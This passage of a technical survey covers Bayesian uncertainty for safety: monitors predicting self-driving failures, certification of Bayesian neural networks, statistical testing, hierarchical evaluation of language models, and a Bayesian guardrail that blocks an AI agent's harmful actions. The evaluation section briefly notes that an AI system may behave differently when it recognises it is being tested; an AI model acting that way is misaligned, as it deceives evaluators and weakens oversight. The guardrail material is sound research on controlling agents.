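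Falconmore concludes that dropout may underestimate uncertainty too much for real-time collision avoidance, that HMC is too inefficient beyond small datasets, and that mean-field inference may be particularly suitable. This is a narrow basis for recommending mean-field inference, whose uncertainty is often too low between clusters of training data. The conclusion about dropout agrees with the survey's conclusion that fast approximations tend to be unreliable.

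### Predicting failures is easier than preventing them

Dropout had better results in a more recent simulation. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated drives into ten equal groups by their dropout uncertainty. A drive counted as a failure if the car collided, left the road or did not finish. The failure rate rose steadily from 1.01% in the least uncertain group to 14.96% in the most uncertain one. After a simple correction fitted on 1,000 training maps, the predicted failure probabilities had a calibration error of 0.014 on 10,000 unseen maps.

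This shows that dropout can rank situations by danger, but about 85% of the drives in the most uncertain group succeeded. A car that refused all of them would give up nearly six successful drives for every failure it avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a failure is compared with a lost drive. In the pedestrian example, braking is the better choice once the probability of harm exceeds 0.001. The same threshold would have ruled out all of these drives, because even the least uncertain group failed at ten times that rate. Some of the failures were less serious than hitting a pedestrian, but when a driving system fails this often, a monitor can't make it safe to use.

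The paper uses the signal in training. It rewards simulated drivers for making their neighbours more uncertain, which creates difficult situations for the neighbours to practise. A false alarm during training wastes only a little computing time.

A second comparison, *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested whether uncertainty about a planned path predicts a collision. It studied UniAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. On recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset, it counted a plan as a collision if the plan brought the car within one metre of another road user, as 8.1% of UniAD's plans did.

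The researchers' own monitor, RiskMonitor, is a small network trained on examples to predict which plans end in collisions. It uses UniAD's internal values, and its better version also uses the predicted positions of other road users relative to the car's path. RiskMonitor averages several networks because collisions are rare, but it does not approximate a posterior over UniAD's weights.

The table's ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen colliding plan gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 50%. The last column is the share of alarms that are correct when the threshold is set to catch half the collisions.

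| Monitor | Ranking score | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64.0% | 12.9% |
| Rule that checks for overlapping paths | 78.6% | 57.9% |
| Ensemble of five | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| RiskMonitor, better version | 90.3% | 63.1% |

Dropout did worst, perhaps partly because the researchers used the spread of the planned path's end point as its risk score. That spread can be large on an empty road, where uncertainty about how far the car will get is harmless, and small when another car is about to cross the planned path. The ensemble avoided this problem by applying the overlap rule to each member's predictions and taking a vote. But its advantage over the plain rule was small on UniAD, and on a second planner, VAD, it ranked plans slightly worse than the rule (70.0% against 71.6%).

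Xiong and colleagues then used RiskMonitor to brake the car to a standstill whenever the predicted risk was high. In NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that generates camera images of dangerous situations, this cut UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. The version without other road users' positions cut it to 26.5%. These results strongly support checking risk at runtime, but they don't support Bayesian estimates in particular, because the monitor learned directly from collisions.

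Dangerous situations were also far more common in this simulator than on a real road. About half of the samples led to a collision, and when RiskMonitor caught half of those, 95% of its alarms were correct, compared with 63% on the recorded drives. The recorded results imply a false alarm on about 2.6% of safe plans, so a car that makes two plans per second would get one about every 20 seconds on average. The alarms would probably come in bursts and cause fewer separate stops, but braking to a standstill even once every few minutes would be unacceptable on a highway.

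How a system reacts to uncertainty can cancel out the benefit of detecting failures better. *Centaur* (2025) tested a planner that switched to a cautious fallback path when its uncertainty was high. The fallback lowered the overall driving score with every uncertainty measure, including the best one, which caught 62.8% of the failures. Measures that caught more failures lowered the score further because they triggered the fallback more often.

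*Centaur* proposes adjusting the planner's weights during the drive instead of switching to a fallback, but this can also fail to correct a wrong plan made with high confidence. The CARLA car used a milder remedy, slowing down at the first sign of uncertainty and stopping only when confidence fell further. A false alarm then delays the car by a few seconds, so engineers can tolerate more of them.

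### Where a wrong threshold can be corrected

A system faces easier conditions when it uses uncertainty to choose training examples, as in the active-learning test of Bayesian adapters. It has no deadline, a poor choice wastes only one label, and the next round of training shows whether the choices helped.

A car has much less time, and an error can kill someone. At 50 km/h, the CARLA car would have had about a second and a half between the first warning and the collision. Its network was small enough to sample repeatedly, whereas an ensemble of five planners like UniAD requires running a far larger network five times. But the researchers were working in a simulator, so they got immediate feedback and could safely let the car crash as often as they needed before setting the thresholds.

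On a public road, passengers notice every needless stop, while a missed warning usually has no visible consequence, because most perception errors don't end in a collision. A team that adjusts its monitor in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it less sensitive. The team needs simulated crashes to find out how many collisions the less sensitive monitor would miss.

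## What can Bayesian methods establish before deployment?

Besides simulated crashes, engineers can use Bayesian methods to collect other kinds of evidence before release. They can prove that a network drawn from the posterior will probably behave safely near a given input, or estimate that probability by sampling. They can also apply Bayes' rule to ordinary test results, which works even for a system with no posterior over its weights.

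### Certifying a region of inputs

A test on one image leaves open what happens on a slightly different one. A certificate covers a whole region of inputs $T$, such as every image that differs from a photograph of a stop sign by at most $\epsilon$ in each pixel. An ordinary network either gives a safe output for every input in $T$ or it doesn't. In a Bayesian network the answer depends on the weights, so Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define probabilistic robustness as a probability over the posterior:

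$$P_{\text{safe}}(T, S) = P_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big(f^w(x) \in S \text{ for all } x \in T\big).$$

$S$ is the set of safe outputs, for example all those in which "stop sign" has the highest score. If $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.95, a network drawn from the posterior has a 95% chance of giving a safe output for every input in the region.

Deployed systems usually average the predictions of many draws, so Wicker and colleagues also define decision robustness, which requires the averaged prediction to be safe for every input in $T$. If each of ten networks fails on a different image in $T$, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0, but the averaged prediction may still be safe for every image because at least nine of the networks are safe on each one.

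Nobody can compute $P_{\text{safe}}$ exactly for a network of useful size. Checking a whole region is NP-complete even when the weights are fixed (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024, *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*), so no known method is fast in every case. Both groups therefore compute bounds on $P_{\text{safe}}$.

### Adding up boxes of weights

Wicker and colleagues' algorithm samples weights from the posterior and puts a box around them, so that each weight can vary by a fixed number of standard deviations. It then sends the box and the region of inputs through the network together. If a weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its input between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 0.36 and 0.66. Combining such intervals layer by layer gives a range that must contain every possible output. If the whole range is safe, the algorithm keeps the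 box.

After many draws, it adds up the posterior mass of the boxes it kept. If the boxes $H_i$ don't overlap and the posterior is a mean-field one, then

$$P_{\text{safe}} \ge \sum_i P(H_i), \qquad P(H_i) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{l_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)\right],$$

where $l_{ij}$ and $u_{ij}$ are the ends of box $i$ for weight $j$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve. Boxes whose outputs are all unsafe give an upper bound in the same way. The result is a proof with no sampling error, because the random draws only determine where the algorithm looks.

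Batten and colleagues illustrate the geometry with a two-weight network whose output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x))$. The input is 1, both weights follow a standard normal distribution, and an output is safe if it is at most 1. The exact value of $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 94.8%. A box from −1 to 1 in both weights is safe and contains 46.6% of the probability. A box from −2 to 2 is not safe, because two weights of 2 give an output of 4. But a negative weight always makes the output 0, so extending the first box down to −3 in both weights keeps it safe and raises its share to 70.6%.

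Batten and colleagues base two algorithms on this observation. Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE) enlarges each box in steps until the verifier can no longer prove it safe. Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE) does the same but uses the network's gradient to stretch the box further in directions that move the output away from the unsafe set. Computing the gradients added at most 3.3% to the running time.

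### Why large networks are hard to certify

The posterior probability of a box is a product over all the weights, so it shrinks exponentially as the network grows. A normal distribution has 99.73% of its probability within three standard deviations of the mean. For 1,000 independent, normally distributed weights, a box that extends three standard deviations either side of each mean contains $0.9973^{1000}$, or about 6.7%, of the posterior probability.

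| Number of weights | Mass within ±3 standard deviations | Half-width that would hold half the mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.7% | 3.4 standard deviations |
| 10,000 | about 2 in $10^{12}$ | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in $10^{1174}$ | 5.0 |

These figures are for a box centred on the posterior mean. A box centred on a random draw has a much smaller average mass, about 1 in $10^{15}$ for 1,000 weights, and drawing more boxes of the same size won't make up for that. The preprint *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) says that the number of boxes has to grow with the square of the number of hidden units. Batten and colleagues say that it has to grow exponentially, and the arithmetic supports them.

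The last column of the table shows that a box for a million weights needs to be only about one and a half times as wide as a box for a thousand, but it is hard to prove that the wider box is safe. Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 inputs of 1, and the weights are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The unit's value then has a standard deviation of 0.32 across posterior samples. But a box of ±3 standard deviations includes the case where all 1,000 weights are at their upper limit, which puts the value 30 above its mean. The verifier has to allow for this case, although it is about 95 standard deviations from the mean and a sampler will practically never draw it.

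Batten and colleagues tested the algorithms on networks that classify MNIST digits, giving each algorithm the same number of calls to the verifier. The table gives the average lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. The weight counts follow from the layer sizes. The allowed change is measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Allowed change per pixel | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
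|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 50 units | 42,000 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| One of 128 | 102,000 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| One of 512 | 407,000 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| Two of 256 | 269,000 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Two of 512 | 670,000 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| Two of 1,024 | 1,860,000 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The largest network classified 68% of the digits correctly, so its bound of zero reflects the limits of the verification as well as the network's errors. The researchers also tested a network on CIFAR-10 photographs, making only its last three layers Bayesian. GIE reached a bound of 35.6%, which covers only the original images because the allowed change was set to zero.

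An allowed change of 0.001 is not much better. Standard image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so the region contains no other image that such a file could store. The certificates for the three largest two-layer networks in the table therefore cover the variation in the weights but practically none in the input.

Several of these networks have useful bounds despite having far more than 10,000 weights, because their posteriors are extremely narrow. In the networks that Batten and colleagues took from earlier work, which include all but the smallest in the table, each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.00001. A box can then extend 4.5 standard deviations either way, enough to hold half the mass for 102,000 weights, and still allow each weight to change by less than 0.00005. If all 784 pixels of a digit were white, the random part of the weights would change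 a first-layer unit's input by only about 0.0003. Predictions from such a network's samples hardly differ, so it would be of little use as a source of warnings.

The averages also don't show how much the bounds differed between images. For a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%, so the verifier succeeded on some images and failed on others, with few cases in between.

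### A coding error and its consequences

That table gives corrected figures for fixed boxes. While comparing the methods, Batten and colleagues found an error in the code for the 2020 paper by Wicker and others that introduced the box algorithm. The code added up the intervals for each weight and then multiplied the totals, when it should have multiplied the probabilities of all the weights within each box and then added up the results for the boxes.

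For example, suppose a network has two weights, and one box covers the lower half of both weights' distributions while another covers the upper half of both. Each box holds 25% of the mass, so the true total is 50%. The code would add the two halves for each weight, get 1 both times, and report 100%. With 1,000 weights, two such boxes would hold almost none of the mass, but the code would still report 100%. Batten and colleagues conclude that the method is correct but that the published results were large overestimates.

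Some later results don't fit the formula either. In the 2023 preprint, Wicker and colleagues certified networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and reported lower bounds above 0.98 for most of the input space. They used five boxes per bound, each extending 2.5 standard deviations in each direction. A network with four inputs, 125 hidden units and five outputs has 1,255 weights. Five such boxes hold less than a millionth of its posterior, so a correct lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ computed from them could not be higher than that. Bounds on decision robustness have the same problem, because the algorithm must assume the worst case for all the posterior mass outside the boxes.

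In the 2025 paper, Wicker and colleagues cite Batten and colleagues but don't discuss the error in the main text. The paper's results for variational posteriors are best treated as tentative until someone recalculates them. In one of these results, the researchers used upper bounds to certify that a network trained on chest X-rays stays uncertain about pictures of digits and clothing, no matter how an attacker changes the pixels within a small range. Such a proof would address the attacks that made unfamiliar images look familiar, but the method gave no useful guarantee for X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels.

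HMC avoids the problem because its posterior is a finite list of stored networks. Each box is a single point, and the bound is the share of these networks that the verifier can prove safe. Certifying a deep ensemble of five networks would take only five ordinary verifications. Computing bounds for the aircraft networks took 0.07 seconds with HMC and 0.54 seconds with the variational version.

In 2023 Steven Adams and others bounded the averaged prediction without using boxes over all the weights. They worked through the network layer by layer with dynamic programming. Wicker and colleagues say this method gives more precise bounds but applies only to decision robustness. The 2025 experiments by Wicker and colleagues still use small networks, with at most a few hidden layers and hundreds of units in each.

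### Sampling instead of proof

Sampling can estimate $P_{\text{safe}}$ without any boxes. Engineers draw $n$ settings of the weights, check each one as an ordinary network, and count the share $\hat p$ that are safe. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error:

$$P\big(|\hat p - P_{\text{safe}}| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

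draws are enough for an error below $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$. An error of 0.01 at 99% confidence takes 26,492 draws. At 4 milliseconds per forward pass, the rate of the A100 chip in the adaptive sampling test, that is 106 seconds. In a laboratory this is a short wait, but a car at 100 km/h would travel 2.9 kilometres in the meantime. The 24 passes that fit into a deadline of 100 milliseconds guarantee only an error below 0.33.

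The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of weights, so a larger network only makes each pass slower. The box method fails altogether on larger networks. The probabilities for the CARLA controllers at the roundabout came from the same kind of sampling, with a simulated drive in place of a forward pass.

A forward pass checks only one input, so certifying a region requires running an ordinary verifier on every draw of the weights. Interval bounds are fast when the weights are fixed, but they sometimes fail to prove that a safe network is safe, so the estimated probability of safety is too low. Batten and colleagues used this approach to check how much their algorithms miss, and the sampled estimate was still higher than the proven bound for most networks. They used only 50 draws, so the estimate for a single image could be off by up to 0.23 at 99% confidence.

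In the 2023 preprint, Wicker and colleagues object that statistical bounds hold only with confidence $1-\delta$ and may not be sufficient where safety is critical. The limitation is real in principle, but making $\delta$ very small takes little computation. Reducing it from one in a hundred to one in a billion raises the number of draws from 26,492 to 107,082, which takes about seven minutes. At that level, a mistake in the code is far more likely than a failure of the bound. A stronger objection is that Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent draws. Draws from a mean-field or Laplace posterior are independent, but successive HMC samples are correlated.

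If every draw is safe, ruling out rare failures takes far fewer draws than Hoeffding's inequality implies, as in the earlier calculation for the braking threshold.

### Safe according to the approximate posterior

Both the boxes and the sampling measure the engineers' approximation of the posterior. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) concede in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* that their bounds "are valid only for a specifically trained BNN", and the same is true of every certificate described so far.

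The difference can be large. In the earlier example of two correlated weights, the mean-field fits had only 14% of the true standard deviation. If the outputs are safe as long as one of these weights lies within two fitted standard deviations of its mean, the certificate would give $P_{\text{safe}}$ as 95%, but under the true posterior the weight lies within that range only 22% of the time.

Narrow posteriors are also easier to certify, because a box spanning a given number of standard deviations is smaller and gives a tighter output range. Choosing an inference method by the size of its certified bound would therefore tend to favor methods that underestimate uncertainty. Even the true posterior is an imperfect standard, because a poor prior can make it misleading on shifted inputs.

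A fair reply to this objection is that the deployed system draws its weights from the approximate posterior, so the certificate is correct about the software that will run. If a robot draws one network at random for each decision, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the long-run frequency with which it draws a network that is safe throughout the region. This frequency is useful to know, but it describes only the randomised program. The probability that the robot will behave safely in the world also depends on whether the region covers the inputs it will meet.

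Covering all inputs is possible for very simple systems. For the aircraft networks, Wicker and colleagues divided the whole input space into 1.8 million regions and computed bounds for each in 61 hours. These regions cover every input within the modelled range, whatever the correct values of the bounds are. The same approach is impractical for images, because splitting each pixel of an MNIST digit into just two ranges, dark and light, gives about $10^{236}$ regions.

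### Plans that depend on a learned model

A robot's safety often depends on a sequence of actions, so a certificate for one prediction isn't enough. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues studied robots that use a Bayesian network to predict how their own position and speed will change. If $x_k$ is the state at step $k$ and $u_k$ the action, the learned model is

$$x_k = f^w(x_{k-1}, u_{k-1}) + v_k,$$

where $v_k$ is random noise. The aim is to bound the probability that the robot reaches a goal region $G$ within $N$ steps and stays inside a safe region $A$ until it gets there. This is called a reach-avoid probability.

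The calculation runs backwards from the last step. The value $V_N(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is in the goal and 0 otherwise. At every earlier step, a state in the goal has a value of 1, a state outside both regions has a value of 0, and a state in the safe region has the average value of the states that could follow:

$$V_k(x) = \int V_{k+1}(x')\,p\big(x' \mid x, \pi_k(x), D\big)\,dx' \qquad \text{for } x \in A,$$

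where $\pi_k$ is the rule that chooses the action. If a robot has a 95% chance of moving to a place from which it succeeds 95% of the time, and no other route, its own chance is about 90%.

Since nobody can solve the integral exactly, the algorithm divides the space of states into cells and finds a lower bound for each. It uses the same boxes of weights as before and keeps only those for which every state in the cell leads to a sufficiently safe next cell. The table compares the bounds with success rates over 100 simulated runs of the learned model. The last two columns are for controllers retrained to raise the bound.

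| Task | Success in simulation | Certified | Success after retraining | Certified after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck moving to a target | 73.8% | 44.4% | 98.6% | 96.0% |
| Car on a zigzag course | 100% | 78.6% | 100% | 85.5% |
| Hovercraft moving to a target | 100% | 66.8% | 100% | 97.1% |

All three tests started near the goal. From other starting points, the bounds could be useless. For starts directly behind an obstacle, the certified probability was zero, although simulated robots got round it safely.

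The best result came from retraining, which raised the puck's success rate along with its certified bound, so the bound was useful as a training target. *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) extends this work. It reports that on the hardest task, optimising for the bound more than tripled the average certified probability and more than quadrupled the number of certifiable states, compared with policies learned only from data.

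They also say that the method doesn't yet scale to the environments used in current reinforcement learning research. One reason is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 10,000 cells for a robot with a four-dimensional state and $10^{25}$ for one with 25 dimensions. In 2021 the researchers tested a simulated car with 25 dimensions, but they looked only one step ahead and didn't divide up the dimensions that don't affect safety.

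The model has another weakness, which a faster computer would not fix. The researchers note that it draws new weights at every time step. Suppose 10% of the posterior predicts weak brakes, and the robot crashes only if its brakes are weak for five steps in a row. With new weights at each step, the robot crashes in fewer than one in 3,000 runs of 30 steps. But a real robot has the same brakes throughout a run, so the probability of a crash is 10%. The certificate treats a lasting gap in knowledge as noise that averages out, even though modeling epistemic uncertainty was supposed to keep the two separate.

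### Learning from tests without failures

Engineers can also treat the whole system as a black box and apply Bayes' rule to its failure rate $\lambda$. With a uniform prior, every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before testing. After $n$ independent tests without a failure,

$$P(\lambda \le b \mid n \text{ successes}) = 1 - (1-b)^{n+1}.$$

For 3,000 tests and $b = 0.001$, this gives 95%. If one test fails, reaching 95% takes about 4,740 tests in total.

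The posterior here covers one number instead of millions of weights, so the calculation is exact. The same calculation applies to a Bayesian neural network, a conventional one or a program without a neural network.

Demonstrating a low failure rate takes a great deal of testing. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers in the United States. The human rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover the distance.

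A uniform prior leaves out what engineers learned from design reviews and simulation. A more optimistic prior would reduce the required mileage, but a regulator could reasonably ask where its exact shape came from. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop and others developed for safety-critical software, requires only a partial statement of prior belief. For example, engineers might state confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $a$. Of all the priors consistent with that statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

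To support the claim that the rate is at most $b$, with $a < b$, the worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $a$ and the rest just above $b$. After $n$ tests without a failure, confidence in the claim is therefore at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-a)^n}{\theta(1-a)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

In 2019 Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and others applied this approach to road tests of autonomous vehicles. Taking the human death rate as $b$ and a tenth of it as $a$, the formula gives the following distances for 95% confidence:

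| Confidence before road testing that the rate is at most a tenth of the human one | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

Compared with RAND's figure, strong evidence from earlier work cuts the required mileage by almost three quarters, while weak evidence nearly doubles it. The disagreement is then about what value $\theta$ should take. A certificate for a Bayesian network does not supply that value, because $P_{\text{safe}}$ is a share of an approximate posterior and the method does not convert it into confidence about deaths per mile.

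All these calculations assume that the test conditions resemble those in deployment. Suppose a car passes 3,000 tests in clear weather, and the bound of 0.001 is correct for those conditions. If 1% of its journeys in deployment are in fog and it fails on half of those, its overall failure rate is at least 0.005, five times the bound. More tests in clear weather would lower the bound without changing the true rate.

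The tests also have to be independent. Three thousand frames from one video of an empty road are closer to one test than to 3,000. The evidence applies to only one version of the software, so after an update engineers have to argue that the old results still apply or repeat the tests.

### Evaluating language models

Evaluators of AI models often have only a few dozen tasks, grouped by subject, and run each task several times because the model's answers vary. If they count every run as independent, they will be too confident in the results. For example, running 50 tasks 20 times each gives 1,000 results. But if the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, these carry only as much information about the overall success rate as 95 independent results. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 5.1 percentage points instead of 1.6.

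In 2025 Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published HiBayES, a framework of hierarchical Bayesian models for this problem. A simple model of this type describes the success probability $p_{ij}$ of task $j$ in subject $i$ as

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha + s_i + t_{ij}, \qquad s_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau_s^2), \quad t_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau_t^2),$$

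where $\alpha$ is the overall level, and $s_i$ and $t_{ij}$ describe how far a subject and a task depart from it. The data determine the two spreads, $\tau_s$ and $\tau_t$, along with everything else.

The main benefit is that estimates for tasks with few runs also draw on data from the other tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in all five runs of a new task, and data from the other tasks indicate a success rate of about 60% and carry as much weight as ten runs. The estimate for the new task is then 11/15, or 73%, instead of 100%. The institute designed HiBayES partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where such corrections make the most difference.

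These models have few enough parameters for accurate sampling, so the approximation errors that affect Bayesian neural networks are a minor concern compared with the assumption that tests resemble use. A hierarchical model can estimate how much success varies between the tasks in an evaluation, and so predict performance on another task of the same kind, but not on kinds of task that the evaluation left out. If an AI system behaves differently when it recognises a test, extra runs will only give a more precise estimate of its behaviour under test. Evaluators can use the posterior to decide where more tests would help, much as active learning chooses which examples to label, but only among the tasks they have already thought of.

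## Can a Bayesian estimate of harm block an AI agent's dangerous actions?

Evaluators can't test an AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out its own actions, in situations they haven't thought of. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case for checking actions at runtime. There are far too many combinations of request and response to check in advance, but a runtime check has to judge only the action the agent proposes. Their proposed guardrail estimates an upper limit on the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks it if that limit is too high. They also prove that such a limit can hold even though nobody knows exactly how the world works.

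### The most cautious theory that is still plausible

This approach assigns posterior probabilities to theories instead of network weights. A theory is a complete description of how the world responds to actions, so it gives a probability for every observation and for harm after every action. Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted past observations well.

The guardrail considers only the theories that the data leave plausible, and uses the one among them that predicts the most harm. Bengio and colleagues explain this choice by comparing the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which one. If the committee votes, the right member may lose. Always following the member who predicts the most harm would be safe, but then one member with a far-fetched theory could block everything.

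Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder. One theory, with a posterior of 0.98, is that the folder holds temporary files, in which case deleting it has a 0.001 probability of harm. The other, with a posterior of 0.02, is that the folder holds the only copy of a hospital's records, in which case the probability is 0.9. The posterior average probability of harm is 0.019, so a guardrail that blocks actions when this average is above 0.05 would allow the deletion. A guardrail that uses the highest probability of harm from any plausible theory would use 0.9 and block it.

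A lower threshold on the average would also block the deletion. The expected-loss rule that made the car brake at 0.001 sets such a threshold when the harm is severe enough. The cautious rule has the advantage of supporting a guarantee about the true theory, even if that theory has little posterior weight.

The first guarantee assumes independent observations from one fixed source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm $h$ and goes by the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the highest product. With enough data, the true theory $\tau^*$ has the highest posterior of all, and then

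$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tau^*).$$

Dividing by $P(\tau^* \mid D)$ gives $h(\tilde\tau) \ge h(\tau^*)$, so the guardrail doesn't underestimate the harm. But the proof doesn't show how much data is enough. Also, an agent's observations aren't independent, because each action affects what the agent sees next.

### Why the true theory stays plausible

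The second guarantee drops the assumption of independence. It holds because data generated by the true theory rarely make that theory look very implausible.

Write $P_t(i)$ for the posterior of theory $i$ after $t$ observations, $p_i(z)$ for the probability it gives to the next observation $z$, and a star for the true theory. The average prediction is $m_t(z) = \sum_i P_t(i)\,p_i(z)$, and Bayes' rule updates the true theory's posterior to

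$$P_{t+1}(*) = P_t(*)\,\frac{p_*(z)}{m_t(z)}.$$

Now take the inverse, $W_t = 1/P_t(*)$, which grows as the true theory becomes less plausible. Since $z$ really does follow $p_*$, the expected next value of $W$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1}] = \sum_{z:\,p_*(z)>0} p_*(z)\,W_t\,\frac{m_t(z)}{p_*(z)} = W_t \sum_{z:\,p_*(z)>0} m_t(z) \;\le\; W_t.$$

The last step holds because the probabilities $m_t(z)$ add up to at most 1. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value.

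For example, suppose a coin is fair, a rival theory is that it lands heads 90% of the time, and both theories have a posterior of 0.5, so $W$ is 2. Heads would lower the true theory's posterior to 0.357 and raise $W$ to 2.8. Tails would raise the posterior to 0.833 and lower $W$ to 1.2. The average of 2.8 and 1.2 is 2, the value before the toss.

Ville's inequality limits how high such a quantity can ever climb. If $W$ is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. The same inequality limited the gambler's winnings in the stopping rule for posterior samples. So with probability at least $1-\delta$,

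$$P_t(*) \ge \delta\,P_0(*) \quad \text{for all } t.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the true theory's posterior has a 95% chance of never falling below a twentieth of its prior, however long the agent runs.

To use this, the guardrail ranks the theories from most to least plausible. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The combined posterior can't exceed 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$ stays on the list. If $\alpha < \delta P_0(*)$, the true theory therefore stays on the list $\mathcal{I}_t$ throughout with probability at least $1-\delta$, and whenever it does,

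$$h_*(a) \;\le\; \max_{i \in \mathcal{I}_t} h_i(a) \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ and action } a.$$

$h_i(a)$ is the probability of harm from action $a$ under theory $i$. One value of $\delta$ applies to the whole run, so the chance that the bound fails doesn't build up with each action.

However, the true theory must be among the candidates. If a coin is fair but the only theories are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time, the posterior swings between them forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each.

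### A game with explosions

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a small simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms, as on a row of slot machines. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, and a hidden list specifies which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of such features it has, and each reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible lists is a theory, and all start out equally plausible.

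If a reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is the expected average reward of the best arm, about 4.1. Higher rewards therefore bring a higher risk of explosion, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails. Each guardrail estimates the probability of an explosion in a different way and rejects an arm if the estimate is above a threshold $C$.

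| Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|
| True theory, which a real guardrail wouldn't know | Almost no deaths at low $C$, many at $C = 0.1$ |
| Average over the posterior | No deaths at low $C$, frequent deaths at higher $C$, and generally less reward than with the true theory |
| Theory with the highest product of posterior and harm | About as cautious as the worst-theory rule with $\alpha$ near 0 |
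| Worst theory on the list, $\alpha$ near 0 | Few deaths, but almost every action rejected and little reward |
| Worst theory on the list, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Worst theory on the list, $\alpha$ near 1 | Few rejections, frequent deaths, and more reward until early deaths outweigh it |

Even the true theory led to many deaths at $C = 0.1$ because the risk builds up over an episode. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the agent would have only a 7% chance of surviving 25 actions. Keeping the risk for a whole episode below 5% would require a threshold of about 0.002 per action.

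Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence only if $\alpha$ is below $0.05/1{,}024$, or about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ this small, the list at the first step includes all 1,024 theories, even the one in which every feature adds reward. Under that theory, an arm with four features has a 45% chance of causing an explosion, while the posterior average is 7%.

With $C = 0.1$, the cautious guardrail would accept only arms with at most two features, about one arm in 18. It would reject all ten arms immediately in 57% of episodes, and in about 90% of episodes at the safer threshold of 0.002. A guardrail based on the posterior average would accept 38% of arms at $C = 0.1$.

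The agent also cannot easily learn which blocked actions are safe, because the guardrail prevents it from trying them. If it may choose only an arm with two of the ten features, the rewards provide information about only those two.

A larger $\alpha$ makes the agent useful but removes the guarantee. In this game, the guaranteed probability that the guardrail doesn't underestimate harm is $1 - 1{,}024\alpha$, which falls to zero once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.001. At larger values of $\alpha$, the guardrail overestimated harm far more often than guaranteed, but mainly for less dangerous actions, where overestimates matter less. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, it usually underestimated the danger when $\alpha$ was large.

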